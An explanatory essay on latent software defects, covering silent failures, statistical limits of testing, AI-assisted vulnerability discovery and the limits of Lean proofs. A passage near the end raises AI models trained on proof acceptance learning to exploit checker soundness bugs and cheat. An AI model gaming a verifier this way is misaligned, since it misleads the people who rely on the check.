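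Cloudflare's programmers had added the limit to control memory use, and it caught the duplicate rows by luck. Because the software crashed, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers began to see errors. Finding the cause took much longer. The database change was reaching machines gradually, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which made engineers suspect an attack. It took about three hours to restore most traffic.

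Many of Cloudflare's customers were better off with the silent failure than with the crash, which exposed the problem but took down websites that did not need bot scores. A program that rejected the bad file, reported it and kept using the previous good one would have avoided both outcomes. The engineers ended the outage by restoring an older file by hand. Jackson makes a similar point about the Ariane 5 rocket, which might have survived if an arithmetic overflow in an irrelevant part of the software had not propagated to the top level.

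Once software detects an error, it must also handle it correctly. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly selected failures in five distributed systems. According to a 2015 summary of the study, 92% of the catastrophic failures resulted from incorrect handling of nonfatal errors. The software had detected these errors, but in many cases the handler was empty or contained only a note such as "TODO". A simple tool that looked for such handlers found 143 new bugs and bad practices, which the developers fixed or confirmed.

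The opposite mistake is to prepare only for visible errors. During a large outage in October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, customers could not open support cases. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains that the support website could bypass the system holding account details if that system failed to respond successfully. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, so the website did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

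The third premise therefore needs a qualification. A run-time check reveals errors only in what it tests, and its usefulness depends on what happens after it detects one.

### Behaviour that is written down and unchecked

According to the fourth premise, latent errors are hard to catch because people often do not write down what the system should do. That is true of much ordinary software, but it does not explain most of the 109 silent failures that Lou and colleagues studied in detail. In 87% of them, the system broke a guarantee that the developers had stated in an API description, other documentation or a configuration setting. The other 13% broke an expectation that nobody had recorded. More than two-thirds violated guarantees as old as the system's first stable release. The sample may exaggerate the share of written guarantees, because users are more likely to report a bug when they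 can point to the documentation.

One of the failures occurred in ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs on different machines keep track of each other. A program can create an entry that should disappear when its connection ends, so that other programs can tell that the program has gone. In this case, a program crashed but its entry remained, so other programs kept trying to contact it.

This guarantee was documented, and Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures in Production Distributed Systems* that the developers also had a test for it. The test created an entry called "/stest", disconnected, waited, and confirmed that the entry was gone. But the fault depended on a rare combination of events that never arose in the test, and the live system had no check for the guarantee, so the error stayed latent.

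Written requirements can also be wrong. Jackson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in 1993. Its software was supposed to prevent the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air, and the written requirement was to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. On the wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned, the wheels did not turn, and the software disabled reverse thrust. The aircraft overran the runway, although the code would have passed a check against the requirement. Jackson also cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents attributed to software, in which coding errors were a cited cause in only 3% of cases. Problems with requirements and usability were far more common.

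The fourth premise would be more accurate if it said that a latent error violates intended behaviour that no working check covers. Sometimes nobody wrote the behaviour down, or it appears only in a manual that no machine reads or a test that tries only one example.

### Defects that nobody imagined

The fifth premise, which people usually conclude from the other four, is false in its plain form. A single test on [4, 6, 8] catches many mistakes that its author never imagined. If somebody proves that the averaging function meets its specification, then no fault in the code can make it return a number other than the one specified, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. But no list can cover a property that nobody stated, such as whether the function should ignore a broken thermometer that reports 999.

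To test how widely existing statements of properties can apply, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues built a tool that turns developers' tests into checks that run inside the live system. It replaces the specific examples in a test with general ones, so that a test about "/stest" becomes a check on every entry of the same kind. The tool converted 672 tests from four distributed systems. The researchers reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported, and the checks detected 15 of them, typically within a fifth of a second. Developers had written most of the relevant tests long before the failures occurred, so they had anticipated the property without anticipating the fault. The sample excludes failures that nobody noticed, so the detection rate for latent defects in general may be lower.

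Very small programs show what can happen when one has only examples. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram (2026) searched through simple Turing machines for ones that add 1 to a number. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a short table of rules. With three states and two symbols, the table has six entries. Of the roughly three million machines of this size, 8,934 add 1 correctly for every input.

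Other machines only seem to work. One gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 6 but returns 9 for an input of 7, when it should return 8. It also fails on every other number whose binary form ends in 111, which is one number in eight overall. Another machine is right up to 14 but returns 20 for 15. Among the four billion or so machines with four states, one is right up to 62 but returns 72 for 63. For machines with two, three and four states, the latest first failures came at 3, 15 and 63 respectively.

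Human carelessness did not cause these faults, since Wolfram found the machines by going through all the possible tables. There is also no general rule for how far to look. If we could calculate, from a machine's size, an input by which any fault must have appeared, then running the machine up to that input would confirm the correctness of any correct machine. A generalisation of Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can do this.

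Wolfram also describes two machines that give the same outputs for inputs up to 26 but different outputs for 27. Neither is wrong in itself, but if a programmer had meant one as a faster replacement for the other, the difference would be a bug.

Wolfram argues that if people could foresee everything a program will do, there would be no point in running it. He concludes that any program worth running can surprise them, and that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with doing anything computationally significant. But foreseeing a program's outputs is different from knowing that they will satisfy a specification. One can prove that a sorting program always returns its input in order and still need to run it to sort a particular list. Wolfram himself proved by mathematical induction that certain two-state machines add 1 to every number, which no amount of running could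 have shown. He allows that such proofs exist in what he calls pockets of reducibility, but how many useful programs fall inside them is an open question. His tiny machines are weak evidence on that question because nobody designed them to be understood, while programmers can choose to write code that is easy to prove things about.

### Silent faults that are easy to exclude, and crashes that are not

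Some silent faults are no harder to rule out than some crashes, so the time at which a defect shows itself is not what matters most. Integer overflow is one such fault. In Java, an ordinary whole number has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a program adds 2,000,000,000 to itself, the total wraps around to −294,967,296 and the program continues without an error message. A Java version of the averaging function would return −147,483,648 as the average of two readings of 2,000,000,000.

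This fault lasted for years in binary search, one of the best-known procedures in computing. Binary search looks up an item in a sorted list by repeatedly going to the middle of the part that remains, which it finds by averaging two positions. Jackson recounts how Joshua Bloch discovered that the version in Sun's Java library failed when the sum of the two positions was too large. The textbook proof had assumed that no overflow would occur.

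Once people think of overflow as a class of error, though, they can exclude it entirely. Python's integers grow as long as they need to, so they don't overflow. Airbus used a tool that analyses code without running it to show that the flight-control software of the A340 and A380 contained no low-level run-time errors, including overflow. Jackson adds that this helps only if some chain of reasoning connects the absence of such errors to what the aircraft must do.

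The AWS outage is a counterexample in the other direction. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, and AWS attributes it to a "latent race condition", a fault that becomes active only when events happen in a particular order. A planning program repeatedly produced plans listing the network addresses where customers could reach the service, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, applied them. Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in force.

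On the night of October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through its plan, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor's check was out of date by then, so the Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service in the region. Attempts to connect failed at once, and it took AWS engineers 50 minutes to trace the outage to the missing addresses. Some services had problems until the following afternoon.

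The failure was impossible to miss, but before that night the fault was as well hidden as any wrong number in memory. AWS had anticipated that an old plan might replace a new one, but its check ran too early. The check would have worked if the Enactor had repeated it immediately before each change, in the same indivisible operation. Lou and colleagues found that in many silent failures, a guarantee also held at first and broke later, so checking it once was not enough.

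| Defect | How it shows itself | What would exclude it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| a word in a list of numbers | the program stops | a type checker |
| integer overflow | a wrong number, with no message | a language without overflow, or a tool that analyses the code |
| a loop that skips the last item | a wrong number, with no message | a proof, once somebody states the formula for an average |
| the DynamoDB timing fault | an outage within moments | a method that covers every possible order of events |
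| no provision for a broken thermometer | a plausible wrong average | nothing, until somebody states what the function should do |

Timing still affects how much harm a defect does, and engineers at least know to look for a defect after an obvious failure. But ruling out a defect in advance depends on someone having stated the property it violates, and on a check that covers the conditions in which that property fails. Ranking defects by visibility works as well as it does because compilers and languages include checks for many of the faults that cause crashes, while programmers have to write their own checks for wrong averages.

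## What testing and years of use can show

Testers can estimate how often a system will fail without knowing what faults it contains, which makes testing attractive when the worry is a defect that nobody foresaw. They run the system many times on inputs drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and count how often it fails. However, demonstrating a low failure rate takes an enormous amount of testing, and somebody has to recognise a failure when it happens.

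### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each run with the same unknown probability p, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long series of successes would take a great deal of luck. To find the largest p that is still believable, statisticians commonly ask when that luck would have a probability of only 5%:

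(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three". It also works for time, so t hours without a failure give a bound of about 3/t failures per hour.

The alarm program with its threshold at 8 degrees fails in one check out of 1,000. Someone who watches 1,000 checks has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. That chance falls to 5% over 3,000 checks, the number of failure-free checks the rule requires for a claim of one failure in 1,000.

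Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence in a bound means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the system is good, but that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good before the tests.

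The rule is practical for modest targets. A backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6, so engineers would need about 46,000 tests without a failure.

Testing is much harder in aviation, where catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a given type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a target of roughly one failure in a billion hours. To show this by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still last 340 years.

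### Three attempts to shorten the test

Two papers from 1993 drew this conclusion for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that such targets are not excessive, because even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of a failure over 30 years.

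Running tests faster than real life would work for a system that receives one input a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, the first failure would take an average of 1.3 years to appear. A flight-control program, however, handles ten or more inputs a second and usually keeps its computer busy, so faster testing would save little time. Computers have become much cheaper since Butler and Finelli wrote, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They think the limit then becomes whether anyone can trust the simulator and the oracle.

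Another idea is to extrapolate from repairs. As testers find and fix bugs, failures get rarer, and a *reliability growth model* extends the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. The 23rd bug, however, would show itself so rarely that testers would wait an average of 340,000 years to find it. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

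Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures come to light first, so each later repair takes longer and improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there's no limit to how bad it might be. They see no way to become confident in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without trouble, so the count of failure-free hours largely starts again.

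Fault-tolerant systems can take a vote among separately written versions of a program. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If their failures were independent, versions that each fail once in a million inputs would fail together about three times in a trillion. But the evidence is against independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard for everybody.

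Measuring how often the versions fail together raises the original problem again. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably not show two versions failing together. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would claim one system failure in about three billion hours, more than 300 times the true interval.

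### What prior evidence adds

Aircraft rely on software and have a good safety record, though nobody tested that software for 340,000 years. Besides testing software, engineers examine how it works and how its developers built it. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results.

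An assessor who starts with no information learns little from failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for such an assessor, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of running another s hours without one. The chance of a further t hours is therefore 50%, and a 95% chance of lasting a given period requires failure-free testing for 19 times that period.

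Better-informed assessors need less testing, but they seldom have grounds for a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence in some bound, and then use the worst-case prior consistent with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars.

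Human drivers in the United States have about 10.9 fatalities per billion miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. If simulations and an analysis of the design have already made the assessor 90% sure that the car's rate is at most 0.1 per billion, it needs fewer. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts the 90% at 0.1 and the other 10% just above 10.9, because among cars worse than human drivers, one with that rate is the most likely to pass the test. The odds that the car is the good one start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The miles without a fatality must therefore be 2.1 times as likely for the good car as for the bad one, which takes about 69 million miles, a quarter of the original distance.

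The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for claims that the next m runs will all succeed, which differs from the worst prior for claims that the failure rate is below a bound. An assessor who uses one pessimistic prior for every claim may therefore still be too optimistic about some of them.

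Bloomfield and Rushby report a larger gain for conventional safety-critical software. If engineers are 95% sure that the software has no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting another 10n. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would be enough to cover that year. If the year also passes without failure, it supports the claim for the next one. The engineer Philip Koopman objects that the earliest passengers bear more risk under this scheme. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start.

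Much of the gain comes from the prior, however. In the worst case, the probability of another 10n hours without failure is 96.4%, compared with 9% for an assessor with no prior information. But an assessor who is 95% sure that the software has no faults can already be at least 95% sure, before any testing, that it won't fail because of one. Testing makes more difference over the next n hours, where it reduces the worst-case probability of failure from 5% to 1.3%.

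The conclusion therefore depends on whether the 95% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its k previous projects. If we start out knowing nothing about the method's success rate, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which reaches 95% after 18 successes. This estimate applies only if the new project resembles the old ones. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics, such as how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false.

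### The assumption that unanticipated defects break

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that the oracle detects every failure. The simple ones also assume that the runs are independent.

Salako and Zhao studied what happens when independence is in doubt. They calculated the worst case for an assessor with a 5% suspicion that failures come in clusters. Confidence at first rises with the number of clean tests, but then falls towards zero. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test, so a million successes are no more informative than one. A very long clean run then starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. Their calculation assigns no probability to the software being perfect, and preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker when that possibility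 is included.

Tests must resemble use. The Patriot missile system could have passed any number of eight-hour runs, because its tracking failed only after about 20 hours of continuous operation. Drawing conclusions from tests also requires assuming that the system stays the same, which is a problem for driverless cars because their makers update them while the test miles accumulate.

If the oracle judges the whole output correctly, the rule of three covers every kind of fault, including those nobody imagined. But if no check would detect a defect, its failures are recorded as successes. If the oracle detects a fraction q of all failures, n clean runs show only that p·q is below 3/n, where p is the failure probability. The bound on p is then 3/(nq), and there is no bound when q is zero.

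If someone ran the faulty averaging function on a million non-empty lists and checked only for crashes, they would find none and could correctly conclude that fewer than about three such lists in a million cause a crash. But if the last number in each list is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, nine in ten of the answers would be wrong.

### Old bugs in well-tested software

Software sometimes keeps a fault through decades of use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described flaws that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used programs. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be unusually secure, that could crash the machine. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers have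 since repaired both.

Anyone can recognise a crash as a failure, so the OpenBSD flaw probably survived because ordinary use seldom or never supplied its activation pattern. In FFmpeg, running the line was evidently not enough to expose the fault, just as the averaging function returns the right answer for [4, 6, 0]. If those five million runs had been a fair sample of real use, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 1.7 million runs of the line. The rate may well have been that low even with the fault present, since the bound limits only how often the software fails.

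In an update the following month, Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed the severity of 1,094. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629.

The total of 37,966 candidates is much less reliable, since nobody had checked most of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates it had at the time. The security company VulnCheck is sceptical even of the published findings. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a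 tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor, with nine undecided. The thousands of confirmed flaws are still enough to show that long use and heavy testing leave many faults behind.

### Do new discoveries mean fewer defects remain?

The same record can be read more hopefully, because people now know about these old flaws thanks to better searching. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148. The improvement does not depend on one model, since the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, publicly available models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*.

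Each successful repair lowers the number of remaining defects, but the best estimate of that number can rise at the same time. Firefox is unlikely to have gained hundreds of flaws between two neighbouring versions, so the earlier search probably missed nearly all of those the newer model found. Anyone who took the earlier search's short list as a sign that Firefox had few flaws left now has reason to raise their estimate sharply, and the newer model may have missed some too.

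The number of defects left after a search depends on how thorough the search was. If each defect has probability q of being found and the search finds F of them, about F(1 − q)/q remain. For the 271 flaws found in Firefox, that would be 30 if the search catches 90% of defects, 271 if it catches half, and about 2,400 if it catches a tenth. The number of flaws found isn't enough to tell which case applies.

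The overlap between two independent searches can give an estimate of how many defects remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's defects. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all defects, there are 20/0.4 = 50 in total. Together they have found 38, so 12 remain. Less overlap would give a higher estimate.

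Anthropic's public list contains some evidence of overlap. VulnCheck counted two duplicates on September 8 and 1,670 on November 2, and thinks other people are finding the same flaws while reports are pending. If so, separate searches are starting to converge, which would be encouraging, but such a sudden jump could also reflect a change in how Anthropic labels its findings. Overlap is also misleading when everyone finds the same easy defects, because the calculation then leaves out the hard ones and the estimated number of defects is too low.

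The method also can't count defects that no searcher would recognise. If two reviewers both assume that the function should include the broken thermometer's 999 in its average, their lists may match exactly, and the estimated number of remaining defects will be zero.

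## What a proof of correctness rules out and what it leaves

A program that has run a million times without failing may still fail on the next input. A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. For most of the history of computing, proofs cost too much for ordinary software. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) reports that Ironclad, a Microsoft project that produced a set of fully proved programs, needed five lines of proof for every line of program, and that informal estimates put the cost at about ten times the usual. AI systems now write proofs quickly and cheaply, so people will more often hear that a program has been proved correct. Such a program can still contain latent defects, but only in certain places.

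### From specification to checked proof

A proof of correctness is an argument that a program meets its specification. The repaired averaging function, whose loop now visits every item, has to return (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n for any non-empty list. The proof relies on showing that after k rounds of the loop, the total equals x₁ + … + xₖ.

- Before the loop starts, k is 0 and the total is 0, so the statement holds.
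- If the statement holds after k rounds, the next round adds xₖ₊₁ to the total, so it still holds after k + 1 rounds.
- The loop runs for n rounds, so at the end the total is x₁ + … + xₙ, and the last line divides it by n.

With the original faulty loop, the first two steps of the proof still hold. But that loop stops after n − 1 rounds, so the total lacks xₙ. To finish the proof, its author would have to show that the last item of every list is zero, which is false. The attempt fails because of the faulty line, even if the author never suspected a mistake there and never ran the function.

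People make mistakes in proofs too, so they write the steps in a formal language and give them to a *checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct, but a computer can easily check a finished proof. As long as the checker is right, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof.

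Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and system for writing and checking proofs. Its checker is called the kernel. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), argues that the kernel should be a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, and that users should not have to trust anything else, including the AI that writes the proofs.

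A correct proof shows that a program meets its specification, provided that the checker, the compiler and the rest of the trusted computing base work properly, and that the machine and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes. A latent defect can therefore remain in the specification, in the trusted computing base, or in the assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

### When the specification asks for too little

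Suppose somebody specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order. This program meets the specification:

```python
def sort(values: list[float]) -> list[float]:
    return []
```

An empty list is in ascending order because it has no two items in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and any sound checker will accept it. Tightening the specification takes several attempts:

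| What the specification requires | A wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|
| the output is in ascending order | one that always returns an empty list |
| it also has as many items as the input | one that returns the right number of zeros |
| it also contains exactly the values found in the input | one that turns [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2] |
| it also contains each value as many times as the input does | none |

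The last version is what most people mean by sorting, but it still sets no limit on how long the program may take.

De Moura suggests making specifications easier to get right by writing them as slow programs that are obviously correct, then proving that the fast program always gives the same result. For sorting, the slow program could try every possible order of the items until it finds an ascending one. This method needs a simple program to compare against, and we have none for tasks like recognising cats in photographs. That is one reason why proofs about neural networks usually concern narrower properties.

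Mistakes in a specification can be hard to see. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude to help prove statements about cryptography, and reports that the model repeatedly changed the order of "for every" and "there exists". The order matters because "for every lock there is a key that opens it" is true of most buildings, while "there is a key that opens every lock" is true only of buildings with a master key. The company recommends writing the statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the AI.

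According to de Moura, proving also exposes bad specifications, because a wrong assumption leads to a statement that nobody can prove. That works when the program and the specification disagree. The empty-list program satisfies its specification, so proving it correct would not reveal the flaw in the specification.

### A proved compression library under attack

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a very widely used compression library written in C, into Lean. The AI wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved properties of it, all with little human guidance. The main theorem about the result, lean-zip, is that for every piece of data d smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level ℓ,

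decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

In slides from March 30 titled *Lean*, de Moura described this result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." But the theorem has the one-gigabyte limit, which de Moura elsewhere attributes to how the AI built its proof. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the equation, so the theorem alone doesn't show that anything gets smaller. The zlib tests and the other proofs help fill that gap.

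In April, Kiran Gopinathan asked a Claude agent to find vulnerabilities in the library, as he reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the original C library to hide that the code came with proofs. He feared that the agent would give up early if it believed the code had no bugs.

The agent relied mainly on *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to make it misbehave. It ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including decompression and the reading of ZIP archives. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib, and used tools that detect memory misuse. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 executions, it had found four inputs that caused crashes. These inputs revealed two bugs, neither of them in the code that the proofs covered.

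One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculated that sum in 64 bits, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result wrapped around to 23. A 156-byte ZIP file could give that value of n as the size of its contents. The runtime would then reserve 23 bytes and write past the end of them as it read the file. Attackers often exploit such *buffer overflows* to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and the Lean release notes (2026) list a fix on April 14.

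The other bug was in lean-zip itself, in the code that reads ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the library. It tried to reserve as much memory as the file's header stated, without checking that against the file's actual size, so a small file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

By the rule of three, 105.8 million fuzzing runs without a memory fault put the rate of such faults in the proved code below about one in 35 million, but only for inputs like those the fuzzers produced. The runs are also limited evidence for the main theorem, which is that the data come back unchanged, because the fuzzers checked only for crashes and memory misuse. Lean itself accounts for much of the absence of memory faults, since Java and other memory-safe languages also prevent most buffer overflows without any proof of correctness. Claude,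 unaware of the proofs, called the library "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed" and attributed this to Lean's type system.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is also part of the trusted computing base, and in July 2026 it accepted a proof of something false. The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

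On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI help, that the conjecture is false. The kernel accepted the proof and listed no extra assumptions. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to launch a company whose product relies on a rival checker he helped write.

Kumar's proof exploited how Lean handles definitions of new data types. Some types take a parameter, as "list of numbers" takes "numbers", and a parameter is *phantom* if nothing stored in the type mentions it. For certain types nested inside others, the kernel worked from a generated copy that omitted phantom parameters, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. Kumar's proof supplied a badly formed expression and used it to derive a contradiction. A system that accepts a contradiction can prove any statement B, because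 if A is true, then "A or B" is true, and if A is also false, B must be true.

Gopinathan traced the problem to the kernel on July 28 and reported it. According to De Moura's postmortem, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour later. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), which contains the repair, are also dated July 28. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, an advisory sent to a security mailing list on August 2, the security researcher Jonathan Brossard (2026) said that no stable release had the repair yet. He also published a demonstration in which the unrepaired kernel accepts 0 = 1 under its strictest settings.

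An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false disproof. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in another programming language, and it did examine the place that Lean's kernel skipped. But when an expression took a field out of a data structure, nanoda did not check that the expression named the right kind of structure. Kumar's proof had an expression with this error in the place that Lean skipped, so the older version of nanoda accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

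Brossard concludes from the episode that independent rechecking was not enough. According to the postmortem, rechecking still works, because fooling both programs took two separate bugs, but users need the latest version of each. That is a fair reading of the Collatz case, since an up-to-date nanoda had the fix. But the notes for Lean 4.33.1 (August 21, 2026) describe another false proof that got past both programs because both misjudged whether an expression was a logical statement. Separately written checkers can fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson found with the 27 program versions they tested.

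Those notes also list faults beneath the kernel. A 32-bit counter tracked how many parts of a program were using an object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could overflow the counter, corrupt the kernel's memory and get a contradiction accepted. Some official releases also still used an older, buggy version of an arithmetic library that Lean depends on. In all, Lean's developers repaired at least five faults between July 22 and August 21 that could lead the system to accept a false theorem. Researchers found several of them with the help of AI models.

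*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows how the compiler can enter the trusted computing base. It concerns a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has an optional shortcut that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Using it, the company proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean lists the shortcut among the assumptions of any theorem that uses it, so a careful reader would have noticed.

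Someone who writes an honest proof is unlikely to run into most of these faults. Kumar's bad definition, for instance, could reach the kernel only through a special program that sent it there directly, because Lean's ordinary front end rejects it. The faults matter more when the author of a proof wants it accepted whether or not it is valid. Developers who reward an AI during training for every proof that Lean accepts may teach it to look for such faults. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying in July, "This is going to keep happening."

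*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* sets out a $256 bet between two Lean and formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-written proof will, within a year, pass the strict checking procedure and then survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. Max bets that one will, because training produces models that cheat and because security specialists learn not to trust any barrier. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks programmers can inspect a suspicious proof in so many ways that at least one will reveal the trick.

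### The machine that a proof assumes

A proof also needs a description of the machine that will run the program. Suppose somebody had tried to prove that the Patriot missile system's software converted clock ticks into seconds correctly. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would have succeeded, because multiplying the number of ticks by 0.1 gives the correct number of seconds. But the registers held a number slightly below 0.1, so the clock would still have drifted. An attempted proof that described the registers accurately would have failed and revealed the fault.

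The best-known attempt to list such assumptions came with the proof of seL4, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed in 2009. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. Klein's team proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a specification of about 4,900 lines requires. The proof took some 200,000 lines. They assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware were all correct. In 2013, members of the team removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled instructions against the C code. The proof does not cover how long operations take, and an attacker can sometimes learn secrets from timing.

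The C compiler CompCert has a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the original program does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study in which they compiled random C programs with several compilers and looked for disagreements. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its proved optimisation stages. They did find bugs in the part that first reads the program, which had no proof. Gopinathan compares this contrast with lean-zip.

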